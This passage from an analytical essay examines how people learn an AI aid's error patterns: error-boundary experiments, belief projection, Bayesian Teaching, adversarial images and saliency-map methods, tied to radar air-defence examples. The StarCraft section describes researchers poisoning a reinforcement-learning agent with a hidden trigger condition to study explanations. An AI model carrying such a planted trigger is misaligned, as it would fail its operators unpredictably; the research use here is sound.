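In those comparisons Marvin erred exactly when an object met the condition. Bansal and colleagues also tried three looser versions, (0, 0.85), (0, 0.7) and (0.15, 0.85), where each pair gives the chance of error outside and inside the region. The last is "two-sided" because Marvin is sometimes wrong outside the region and sometimes right inside it.

The best policy is the same in all four conditions. Inside the region, Marvin's chance of being right is 0, 0.15, 0.3 or 0.15, depending on the condition. These are all below the 0.8 threshold, so the worker should always override. Outside the region, the chance is 1, 1, 1 or 0.85, so the worker should always accept. The table gives this policy's expected payoffs in cents, using an invented figure of 25 in every 100 objects falling inside the region.

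| Chance of error (outside, inside) | Accepting one object outside | Accepting one object inside | Best policy, 100 objects | Accepting all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 4 | −16 | 300 | −100 |
| (0, 0.85) | 4 | −13 | 300 | −25 |
| (0, 0.7) | 4 | −10 | 300 | 50 |
| (0.15, 0.85) | 1 | −13 | 75 | −250 |

In the one-sided conditions, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over the game and reached 100 per cent. In the two-sided condition, it stayed close to 50 per cent. The chart's axis is labelled "% Correct", so the researchers may have scored each choice by how that round turned out, but even then the best policy would have scored about 85 per cent. Bansal also reports that two-sided errors reduced scores much more than one-sided errors did in a separate study of model updates on the same platform.

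Stray errors probably account for much of the difficulty. In a one-sided condition, every error proves that the object is in the region, because Marvin never errs anywhere else. In the two-sided condition, Marvin is only about 5.7 times as likely to err on an object inside the region as on one outside it (0.85 divided by 0.15). If a quarter of the objects are in the region, 100 rounds will produce about 21 errors inside it and 11 outside, so about a third of the errors will be misleading. Someone who revises her theory after every loss, as the worker with the small circles did, will keep replacing good theories with bad ones.

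Three two-valued features make eight kinds of object, and a worker would see each kind about 12 times in 100 rounds. A worker who kept a tally could therefore tell which kinds Marvin usually gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a scratchpad that recorded and summarised the errors might help people cope with a somewhat more complex error boundary. It would probably help even more with a noisy one.

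Workers in the two-sided condition also had less reason to learn the pattern. On the table's assumption, the best policy earns 75 cents per 100 objects instead of 300, and a worker who presses "compute" every time earns only 75 cents less than that policy. Some workers may have done so, which would count as a wrong choice on every object outside the region. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the difficulty of the pattern from the smaller reward for finding it. A fairer comparison would raise the payment for correct acceptances until finding the pattern was worth the same amount in every condition.

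The (0, 0.7) condition raises a similar doubt. Bansal and colleagues note that fewer than half the workers trusted Marvin in some rounds where it was right, and take this as evidence that noise interferes with learning. But Marvin correctly classifies 30 per cent of the objects inside the region, where overriding it is still the best policy. If those were the rounds in question, the workers had as good a reason to override Marvin as the radar crew has to override the 12 real missile warnings in the corridor.

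### Planted failures in StarCraft

Marvin's workers found clean patterns by themselves, but players in a more complicated game apparently could not. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a study from an explainable-AI programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Participants with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the strategy game StarCraft 2 played a small custom version and could hand part of the work to an AI trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

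The researchers had "poisoned" the AI so that it failed in about a third of the enemy waves. In situations defined by combinations of the positions, health or numbers of units, it stopped attacking and only moved towards the enemy. In one version, the AI failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

That condition is a single conjunction of two literals, as simple as "small and circular" by the measure that Bansal and colleagues use. It is easy to teach but very hard to guess, because hardly anyone would think to check whether the number of marines was odd. Counting literals therefore underestimates how hard a pattern is to discover when it depends on a feature that people do not normally notice.

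The players' understanding and results improved after they received explanations, and Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without them. Besides choosing when to use the AI, some players then moved their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter, which prevented the failure. Knowing a failure condition can therefore help operators even when they are not deciding whether to accept a label.

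The teaching took considerable effort. An experimenter led players through a tutorial and each explanation, and had them read the explanations aloud and reflect on them. Even so, some players decided after a few early failures that the "AI is terrible", and others rejected correct explanations because no human would fail in that way. Druce and colleagues give no sample size here and leave the full findings to another publication, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the improvement was. The players had also played with the AI before they saw the explanations, so practice may account for some of the gain.

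Druce and colleagues conclude that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better partner than a more capable but complicated one. They did not compare two such AIs, but the invented radar crew's payoffs show when the claim would be true. Suppose a simple aid is right on 80 of 100 alarms, and its 20 errors all fall under one condition. A crew that knows the condition accepts only the other 80 labels and scores 80. Suppose a more capable aid is right on 90 alarms, but its errors have no visible pattern. The crew's best option is then to accept every label, which scores 50. The more capable aid would have to be right 96 per cent of the time to match the simple aid's score. If accepting a wrong label lost only as many points as accepting a correct one gained, 90 per cent would be enough.

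All of this depends on the crew learning the condition. A crew that doesn't know it and accepts all the simple aid's alarms scores 0. Giving up accuracy for a cleaner error pattern therefore means relying on training, and the Patriot programme shows how that can go wrong.

Bansal and colleagues more cautiously recommend that, if two models are about equally accurate, developers choose the one whose errors are less stochastic. If that model is slightly less accurate, developers should estimate whether people's better use of it makes up the difference. Bansal and colleagues also warn that making an error boundary more parsimonious may make it more stochastic. Whoever writes a card faces the same conflict. Suppose the hospital classifier errs on old patients with high blood pressure and young patients with low blood pressure. A card that mentions only the second group is shorter, but the classifier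 is wrong about a third of the patients the card treats as safe, assuming again that the four combinations are equally common.

### Learning without the answers

Marvin's workers learned the result immediately after each choice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without such feedback. Participants answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation measured how much people still relied on it.

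When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. When they did not see the answers, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent respectively, and Jones and colleagues treat the two chatbots as equally persuasive.

"Always wrong" is about as easy a pattern as an aid could have, with no exceptions and no features to learn, yet people did not detect it. They had little basis for judging the answers, since students in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent of the questions right, no better than guessing. A chatbot that argues its case differs from an aid that shows a label, but the difference may not matter much here, since in another of the experiments the benefit of a record of good advice was not significantly greater for the chatbot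 than for a one-line hint.

Jones and colleagues, reviewing older work on human advisers, note that people can sometimes judge an adviser without being told the answers, for instance when the adviser is much less accurate than they are. Their own knowledge then serves as feedback. A radar operator can judge an aid this way on tracks that are easy to identify. This is hardest on ambiguous tracks, where the operator most needs to know whether to believe the aid.

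Supplying the answers may not be enough either. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail: the person's stated belief about the AI may not change, it may change in the right direction but too little, or it may change while the person relies on the AI as before. If beliefs do not change, a summary of the aid's cumulative performance might help. If beliefs change but behaviour does not, the person needs a clearer link between the two, such as the card's instruction to hold fire.

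Air-defence crews get much worse feedback than Marvin's workers did. If a crew holds fire on an aircraft that then lands at a friendly airfield, they learn that the alarm was false only if they can track it that far or someone tells them. If they fire, they may learn what the target was from wreckage or an inquiry. They also have few cases to learn from. A worker in the assembly-line game could see 100 objects in a sitting, while all the US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign.

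Training on recorded tracks whose identity is known would give operators more cases and immediate feedback, but it could teach them only the errors that the recordings contain. A crew that practised on thousands of recordings of ordinary flights would learn nothing about false missiles caused by interference.

### From Marvin to a neural network

The experimenters placed Marvin's errors in a region describable in a few words, using features that the worker could see and name. No one arranges the errors of a neural network trained on radar tracks in this way. The console may show speed, height, heading, rate of descent and several identification replies, and most of these are continuous. An operator who suspects that the network errs on fast tracks must also find the speed above which it does so.

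A network's errors seem likely to be closer to the two-sided condition than to the clean one. Bansal and colleagues expect error boundaries to be fuzzier in practice, and all the causes of stochasticity they list can affect a learned classifier. Any description short enough to teach will probably miss some errors and include some correct labels.

Before the StarCraft study, Druce and colleagues trained a network to play Amidar, an old Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. It seemed to play intelligently, dodging down side streets at the last moment. But its score collapsed when the researchers removed enemies or marked part of the board as already visited, changes that should not have made the game harder. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations and that its choices had no meaningful explanation. A person watching it play would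 have had little reason to expect that removing an enemy would lower its score.

The Amidar network chose moves in a game instead of classifying objects, and its failures appeared when the researchers altered the game. The training method also made a difference. After training on 10,000 variants of another game, one algorithm coped with 90 per cent of new variants and another with 80 per cent. The Amidar result therefore shows that a learned system can fail in ways people would not guess, but it does not show how often a well-trained radar classifier would do so.

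*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that grouped similar inputs into regions where a language model was likely to fail and taught users the patterns, an approach that it says "has not fully succeeded". The regions may have been too noisy, but it is equally possible that the descriptions or the teaching were poor.

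None of these studies measured error rates inside and outside a teachable region for a network that classifies radar tracks, so the comparison with the two-sided condition is a conjecture. The error rates would almost certainly differ too. In the (0.15, 0.85) condition, Marvin is wrong at least 15 per cent of the time however small the region is, so that condition cannot describe an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time.

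A good network might look more like the corridor, with its pair of (0.025, 0.4). Those errors are also two-sided, but they are 16 times as likely inside the region as outside, so each one is a better clue than one of Marvin's errors. However, only 10 of them occur in 100 alarms. An operator might wait months to see enough errors to suspect the corridor, while an engineer with a few thousand labelled tracks could check for it in an afternoon.

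## What people assume about a neural classifier

Operators of a neural network get no list of its errors, but they still expect it to fail on some cases and not on others. They usually expect the aid to classify an object as they would, which is called belief projection. They therefore expect errors on cases that look difficult and none on cases that look easy. "It errs where I would struggle" is a condition an operator can state, so it bears on premise 3, that a learned classifier's errors fall under no such condition. Operators can apply it without training, using only what they can see. Its usefulness depends on how closely the network's errors resemble a person's.

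### One's own eyes as a stand-in

*Mental models of AI-based systems* (Bos, Glasgow and colleagues, 2019) examines how well people could predict an image classifier's performance. *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that people did not learn to predict the classifier over several trials.

The participants also tended to assume that the classifier's vision worked in some of the ways they believed their own did, which the researchers call "effective anthropomorphism".

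An invented example shows why this strategy can work immediately and then stop improving. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 30 of 100 photographs. Twenty of the photographs look ambiguous to a person, and the classifier gets 14 of these wrong. The other 80 look clear, and it gets 16 of them wrong. Without any practice, someone who predicts failure on the ambiguous photographs and success on the clear ones is right 78 times, compared with 70 if she always predicts success. To improve much further, she has to work out how the 16 clear photographs the classifier gets wrong differ from the 64 it gets right, and they all look equally clear to her. She can learn from feedback that a prediction was wrong, but not which feature of the photograph caused the classifier's error.

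Projection can also do no better than the always-accept baseline. In the 2022 experiment, people predicted whether a classifier would label photographs as baseball-related. The classifier was right about 14 times in every 20, so a person who always predicted success would have scored about 14. Participants who had only the photographs and feedback averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 correct predictions in three successive blocks. They could recognise what the photographs showed about 98 per cent of the time, so pure projection would also have scored nearly 14. They scored lower because they tried to guess which photographs the classifier would get wrong.

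Projection can also lead operators to trust an aid too little. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* compares human and machine classifications of 4,800 images and finds that the two make different types of errors even when they are about equally accurate. Some images were relatively easy for the machines even though at most one person in six classified them correctly. An operator who assumes that the aid struggles with the same images people do would doubt it on those images, where its advice is most useful.

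### The Bayesian Teaching experiment

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, measured projection directly and tried to reduce it. They told 631 online participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. Each participant saw 150 photographs and predicted which of two categories the robot would pick for each. The robot, a version of the widely used image-recognition network ResNet-50, classified 50 of the photographs correctly and the other 100 incorrectly. For the misclassified photographs, the two options were the true category and the robot's mistaken one. Participants got no feedback on their predictions.

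A person who recognised every object and assumed that the robot did too would predict all 50 correct classifications and none of the 100 errors, for an overall fidelity of 33 per cent. A person who guessed would score 50 per cent on both kinds of photograph. The 76 participants who saw only the photograph and the names of the two categories correctly predicted the robot's classification for 85.3 per cent of the photographs it got right and 32.5 per cent of those it got wrong. These results are closer to those of a person who assumes that the robot recognises the same objects they do, even though the participants' overall fidelity, 49.8 per cent, was about the same as guessing.

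Familiarity with the categories strengthened this pattern. Seven other people rated whether they could tell each pair of categories apart. On pairs these raters found easy, such as barns and flagpoles, participants were better at predicting the robot's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors. On harder pairs, such as two breeds of terrier, participants were less sure of the right answer and so more willing to choose the wrong one as the robot's answer.

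Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation. One was a saliency map, which marks the parts of the photograph that most affected the robot's output. The other was a set of four labelled photographs from the training data, two from each category. To choose these examples, the researchers used Bayesian Teaching, a method that simulates what a learner would conclude from a set of examples before showing it to anyone. The simulated learner compares the new photograph, *d*, with the pair of examples from the robot's chosen category, *A*, and with the pair from the other category, *B*. It then computes

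*f*(*d* | *A*) / (*f*(*d* | *A*) + *f*(*d* | *B*)),

where *f*(*d* | *A*) measures how well the photograph fits with the pair from *A*. If it fits nine times as well with the two flagpoles as with the two barns, the simulated learner gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.9. The researchers called a set of examples helpful if this probability, for the category the robot had picked, was above 0.8. For comparison, they also used "random" sets whose probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

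The experiment had 15 conditions. Participants saw helpful examples, random examples or no examples. They also saw a coloured saliency map, one that blurred the unimportant parts, or no map. The categories had either their real names or the labels "Category A" and "Category B". The researchers left out the combination of anonymous labels and no examples because participants could only have guessed.

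The main comparison was between 76 people who got no explanation and 66 who got real category names, helpful examples and maps. Overall fidelity was 55.0 per cent with explanations and 49.8 per cent without. Participants who got explanations predicted more of the robot's errors (44.0 per cent, against 32.5) but fewer of its correct answers (78.9 per cent, against 85.3).

Maps helped people to predict errors, especially on familiar categories. In one photograph of a barn, the map showed that the robot had paid more attention to the weathervane than to the building, which suggests an error to anyone who knows what a barn looks like. Helpful examples helped people to predict correct answers, especially on unfamiliar categories. Someone who cannot tell two terrier breeds apart can learn the difference from the examples. However, the benefit of examples depended on which ones were chosen, since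 across all conditions people who saw examples did not predict the robot significantly better than people who saw none.

The simulated learner had a similar limitation. Its probabilities tracked how well real participants predicted the robot's correct answers, but had no detectable relation to how well participants predicted its errors. This may be because Yang and colleagues built the learner from the same network as the robot. That was a reasonable choice because such networks predict human labels well, but people and the network differ most on the photographs the network gets wrong.

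*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes a mechanism for how maps change people's predictions. People start by assuming that the machine agrees with them. They then compare the explanation on the screen with the one they would give for their own answer, and the less similar the two are, the weaker that assumption becomes. On this account, a map helps little when people don't know what a good one would look like, which fits the finding that maps worked best on familiar categories.

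### More doubt or better doubt

Fidelity may have risen because explanations helped people to distinguish the robot's errors from its correct answers, or only because explanations made people more suspicious. Without explanations, participants predicted an error on 32.5 per cent of the photographs the robot got wrong and 14.7 per cent of those it got right. With explanations, they did so on 44.0 and 21.1 per cent. Participants without explanations were therefore about 2.2 times as likely to predict an error when the robot was wrong as when it was right, and the ratio was almost the same with explanations, at 2.1.

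The extra predictions of error were better than random, though. If the people without explanations had switched a random 17 per cent of their predictions of success to predictions of error, they would also have caught 44 per cent of the errors, but their score on the robot's correct answers would have fallen to about 71 per cent. The people with explanations scored 79 per cent on those answers.

However, people who become more suspicious may first doubt the photographs that already look most doubtful to them, rather than doubting photographs at random. Signal detection theory allows for this by separating people's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their readiness to raise an alarm. The usual measure of that ability, *d′*, is zero for guessing. Calculated from the group averages, *d′* was about 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them, so most of the change looks like a greater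 readiness to doubt the robot.

Doubting the robot more readily was bound to help in this experiment, because the robot misclassified two thirds of the photographs. A person who recognised every object and always predicted that the robot would be wrong would have scored 67 per cent, well above either group. Nobody told participants the error rate or gave them feedback, so they had no way of knowing this.

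### An aid that is usually right

No one would give a radar crew an aid that is wrong two thirds of the time. To see what the same explanations might do with a better aid, let *e* be the classifier's error rate, *s* the share of its correct answers that people predict and *c* the share of its errors that they predict. Overall fidelity is then

(1 − *e*)*s* + *ec*.

The table applies this formula to a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time. The calculation keeps *s* and *c* the same, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether they would change with the better classifier.

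| Correct predictions (per cent) | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5 | 44.0 |
| Overall in the experiment | 49.8 | 55.0 |
| Overall if the classifier were right 90 per cent of the time | 80.0 | 75.4 |

If the classifier is right in 90 per cent of cases, explanations would lower fidelity from about 80 to about 75 per cent, while always predicting that the classifier is right would score 90 per cent. Explanations raise fidelity by 11.4 points when the classifier errs and lower it by 6.4 points when it is correct, so they raise overall fidelity only if the classifier errs in more than about 36 per cent of cases.

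The assumption could easily be wrong. People who see a strange map on most photographs may become suspicious of everything. A better classifier would show them fewer strange maps, so they might doubt fewer of its correct answers. Yang and colleagues also drew many of their categories from the ones that were easiest, hardest or most confusing for the network, so its errors may have been unusually easy or hard to predict.

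Fidelity also counts a missed error and a needless doubt equally, although a missed error may do much more harm. In 100 cases with 10 errors, explanations would lead people to catch about one more error and doubt about six more correct answers. If an operator overrode the aid whenever he predicted an error, then under the radar crew's payoffs (1 for a correct acceptance, −4 for a wrong one) he would score 49.7 without explanations and 48.6 with them. He would score 50 by accepting everything. Explanations would be the best option only if a wrong acceptance lost between about 5 and 13 times what a correct one earned. Below that range, he would do better without explanations, and above it, he would do better to override everything.

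### Foreseeing the machine's mistakes

Some experiments have found people surprisingly good at anticipating a network's errors. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used pictures that researchers had generated or altered to make a classifier give a wrong label. In their first experiment, participants saw patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, such as a golden blob it labelled "bagel". Given a choice between the network's label and one taken at random from another picture, they chose the network's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

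Zhou and Firestone emphasised that in each of their eight experiments, more than 80 per cent of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argue in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this measure exaggerates the agreement. In two of the experiments, participants chose from 48 labels for each of 48 pictures, so a person guessing at random would match the machine about once. Anyone who matched it at least twice counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it exactly once. By this standard, 45 per cent of participants guessing at random would have counted as agreeing with the machine.

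Dujmović and colleagues therefore calculated the average agreement in each experiment, shown here beside the original measure.

| What participants saw and did | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
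| Patterns: "What is this?", from 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static: match a label to one of 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: guess the machine's wrong digit | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Altered photographs: machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects: machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two experiments with 48 labels are especially relevant to projection. In one, participants tried to think like a machine, and in the other, different participants said what the picture looked like. Average agreement with the network was 10.1 per cent in the first and 10.0 per cent in the second, so trying to think like a machine made almost no difference.

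Dujmović and colleagues also showed how much the result depends on the alternatives. They offered people four labels for each of ten patterns. People agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time when the three wrong labels were random, but only 28.5 per cent of the time when the wrong labels were chosen to share a visible feature with the picture, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. One picture, an orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, had "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. People did no better than chance on static-like images that the researchers generated themselves.

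This reply weakens the claim that people and networks see alike more than the claim that people can sometimes guess a network's label. If an aid chooses only between "missile" and "not missile", an operator might guess its answers fairly well. But Zhou and Firestone's participants already knew that the machine had given a surprising answer and only had to say which one, while an operator has to know when the answer is wrong.

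Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) studied that question in *When will AI misclassify?* using ordinary, unaltered photographs, some of which many different classifiers consistently get wrong. People accurately predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. They could also predict which wrong label the machines would give, and could still anticipate errors when the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream. This is the best evidence here against the strong reading of premise 3, because untrained people recognised likely errors from the picture alone.

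The errors on these photographs often have a visible cause, though. A bird casting a shadow looks like a sundial, and a straw beach umbrella looks like a broom. Many classifiers get the photographs wrong, so the set probably leaves out errors caused by a peculiarity in one network's training data. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people can sense how hard a picture is to classify, which is roughly what projection would let them do. Even participants who got no explanation in the Bayesian Teaching experiment predicted errors more than twice as often when the robot was wrong as when it was right.

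Explanations may still help with such pictures. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the Bayesian Teaching experiment, found that saliency maps and examples both helped people catch errors on them. Maps were more effective, and the benefits were not additive when people saw both.

In all these experiments, people predict the machine's answer before they see it. An operator who already has the answer often doesn't need to predict anything. If the aid labels a clear picture of a barn "flagpole", the operator can see that the label is wrong and override it. A mental model of the aid becomes useful when the picture is too unclear for the operator to check the label, and in those cases all he can infer from projection is that the picture may be difficult for the aid too.

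### Expecting the machine to do better

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found that people expect an AI to score much better than they do, so they don't simply project their own abilities onto it. In the study, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. Those who got no feedback put the AI 3.0 points above themselves on average, but other people only 0.8 points above.

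Feedback corrected most of this within four to six sets. But after 16 sets, participants still rated accurate AIs about 0.6 points higher than people who performed similarly. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less between types of problem than another person's. An operator who believes this has little reason to look for types of problem where the aid fails.

Kelly and colleagues analysed these beliefs with item response theory, a method that test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people answering them. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

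1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*)),

where *θ* is the ability of whoever is answering, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *e* here is the mathematical constant 2.718. Kelly and colleagues applied this approach to what people believe about an AI's ability, as well as to what they believe about their own.

Under the model, someone can think an AI is better than he is at every question and still assume that the same questions are hard for it. Suppose a man puts his own ability at 0 and the AI's at 2. On a question of difficulty 0, he gives himself a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly and the AI 88 per cent. On a question of difficulty 2, he gives himself 12 per cent and the AI 50 per cent. He will be badly surprised if the AI fails on the questions he finds easiest, because he expects it to do best on those.

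This suggests another reading of the Bayesian Teaching results. Someone who recognises a barn will predict that the robot answers "barn" if he believes either that the robot is nearly always right or that it sees as he does. Either belief will lead him to predict the robot's correct answers well and its errors badly, particularly with familiar categories. The two beliefs need different remedies, because a reliability figure might correct the first, but someone who holds the second would not learn from it where the robot's vision differs from his own.

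People project their own choices onto other people as well as onto machines. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made choices in problems such as the prisoner's dilemma and predicted what a generative AI or other people would choose. On average, their own choices influenced their predictions about the AI 0.87 times as strongly as their predictions about people. But their average predictions were considerably more accurate for people than for the AI. Projecting onto other people works fairly well because they often choose as we do.

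A network that fails on easy cases violates the usual expectation, but such failures did not clearly reduce people's willingness to pay for an AI's help in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, the diagram experiment. Participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams, with its errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use it on further diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could well be chance.

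Earlier studies had found that people judge a system less accurate after it fails at something easy. Participants in this study showed a trace of the same effect, as errors on easy diagrams did more to lower their stated expectations of how useful AI would be to them. However, even the number of errors had only a weak effect on their bids. People who saw one error in ten bid 27 cents on average, and people who saw five bid 21. If the AI had kept succeeding at those rates, the chance to use it would have been worth 20 cents less to the second group, but they bid only 6 cents less.

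The experiment compared average bids, so it could not show whether people had learned where the AI failed. Someone who had learned that it failed on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. The researchers suggest that reliance depends partly on how clearly users perceive what a tool can and cannot do. Errors that match users' expectations make this easier because users can generalise from fewer cases, but a tool can be predictable without resembling a person. For example, people readily rely on calculators, whose abilities are very different from a person's.

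Radar operators may start with different expectations from those of the people in these experiments, who judged photographs, trivia and diagrams. Operators have no everyday experience of reading radar tracks, so they are more likely to expect a neural network to classify tracks the way the Army taught them to. A crew that has used the four-line rule for years might assume that a network showing the same label also bases it on the track being fast, steep, inbound and silent. They would then watch for silent jets in the return corridor and trust the network elsewhere, even if its errors had nothing to do with silence. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested people who were moving from a rule-based aid to a learned one. A trainer could check it by asking such a crew to predict the network's labels on recorded tracks before they had seen any of its labels.

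## Saliency maps

The crew that expects a neural network to apply the old four-line rule might reconsider if the console showed which measurements had produced each label. Saliency maps show which parts of a picture produced its label, usually by colouring them. They are among the most widely used explanations of image classifiers, so they are an important test of premise 4, that explanations do not make up for the missing list of errors.

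### How two methods make a map

One way to find out which parts of a picture matter to a classifier is to hide some of them and see what happens to its score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this with random masks:

1. Make a small grid and open or close each cell at random.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, smoothing the edges of the cells, and shift it by a random amount.
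3. Lay this mask over the picture, so that everything behind a closed cell goes dark.
4. Run the classifier on the masked picture and record its score for the class of interest.
5. Repeat with many masks, and give each pixel the average score of the masks that left it visible.

In symbols, the importance of pixel *u* is

*S*(*u*) = Σ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) *M*ᵢ(*u*) / (*N* × E[*M*]),

where *I* is the picture, *M*ᵢ is one of *N* masks, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, *f* is the classifier's score, and E[*M*] is how open the masks are on average.

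As an example with invented scores, suppose a photograph of a lorry has only two parts, the lorry and the road, and each mask is equally likely to show or hide each part.

| Visible | Score for "lorry" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Lorry only | 0.2 |
| Road only | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.9 |

The average score is 0.55 when the lorry is visible and 0.85 when the road is, so the map highlights the road. The classifier gives the right label for the full picture, but mostly because of the background.

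RISE needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. A buyer could therefore use it on an aid whose design the manufacturer keeps secret.

Grad-CAM needs access to the inside of the network. It works on convolutional neural networks, which apply learned filters across a picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, because they expect these to combine meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, with information about position. The method then works as follows:

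1. Run the picture through the network and keep the last feature maps, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on.
2. For the class of interest, compute the gradient of the score *y* with respect to every number in these maps, meaning how fast *y* would rise if that number rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over each feature map *A*ₖ to get a single weight, *α*ₖ.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results.
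5. Replace negative values with zero, since they probably belong to other classes, and stretch the grid over the picture.

The result is max(0, Σ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ). Suppose one filter gives a value of 3 at the lorry's wheels and has a weight of 0.1, while another gives 2 along the road and has a weight of 0.6. The wheels then get 0.3 and the road gets 1.2, so this map marks the road too.

Grad-CAM is fast because it runs the network once forwards and part of the way back, whereas RISE runs it once for every mask. But Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last feature maps were 14 cells by 14, so each Grad-CAM map has 196 cells however detailed the photograph is. It can show that the region containing a cat mattered, but not whether the stripes or the ears did.

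### What a map leaves out

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that correctly labelled a photograph "train". The saliency map marked the lines on the ground beneath the train. The network also gave the label "train" to a photograph without one, and the map marked something that looked like a rail. The network may have learned to treat rails as evidence of trains.

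Anyone who took a marked background as a sign of error would have been right about the second photograph but wrong about the first. A map shows which part of the image influenced the label, but not whether the label is correct or what feature the network detected there. The network might have learned to detect rails, parallel lines or gravel, and the map would colour the same area in each case.

A saliency map cannot mark a cause of error that has no location in the image. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that this rules out brightness and contrast, since neither belongs to particular pixels. A map also cannot mark something that is missing. When their network failed to detect an animal, the map for that animal was usually almost blank.

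A marked background may still be a clue that the label is wrong, but the operator needs to know how strong the clue is. Suppose an aid gets 90 of 100 labels right, and the map marks the background for 6 of the 10 wrong labels and 27 of the 90 right ones. A label with such a map is then right 27 times in 33, or 82 per cent of the time. That is above the radar crew's threshold of 80 per cent, so an operator with their stakes should accept the label. If the map marked the background for only 9 of the right labels, the figure would be 60 per cent and the operator should override the label.

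These rates can also change when the aid moves to a new place. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, trained networks to identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras and tested them on pictures from new sites. Even when the label was right, Grad-CAM maps could mark tree branches as well as the animal. With ordinary training, a score for map quality fell from 0.778 at familiar sites to 0.584 at new ones. An operator who had learned at the old sites that odd maps mean errors might therefore reject correct labels at the new ones.

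### Reading a map against one's own

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* gives a formula for how people compare a map with the ones they would have drawn themselves. With two possible labels, A and B, a person's odds that the classifier will choose A change as follows:

new odds of A = old odds of A × *e*^(*k*(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

Here *s*_A and *s*_B are the similarities, from 0 to 1, between the map on the screen and the person's own maps for A and B. The number *k* sets how strongly similarity affects belief, and *e* is 2.718.

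Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that a classifier will call a picture "lorry" and not "train", or odds of 4 to 1. The map marks lines on the ground. Its similarity is 0.3 to the map she would have drawn for "lorry" and 0.8 to the map she would have drawn for "train". If *k* is 5, the odds fall to about 0.33 to 1, and she now gives "lorry" a 25 per cent chance. But if she would have drawn the same map for both labels, the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

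To test this, the researchers had one group of participants outline the regions of 89 photographs they thought mattered for a given label. Another 41 participants predicted the classifier's labels without maps, and 46 did so with maps. The classifier was wrong about 59 of the photographs. Maps raised the fidelity of participants' predictions by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when the classifier was right. The average gain was 8 points, but 33 of the 89 maps made predictions worse.

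The formula's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's responses across the photographs. This overstates how well the formula explains the effect of maps, because the starting beliefs it used came from people who had judged the same photographs without maps, and many answers would have been similar with or without maps. Still, the formula predicted responses better than those starting beliefs alone.

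The high error rate favoured the maps here, as it did in the Bayesian Teaching experiment. If the classifier were right 90 per cent of the time and the two effects stayed the same size, maps would lower overall fidelity by about 1.3 points.

### Predicting new cases from old maps

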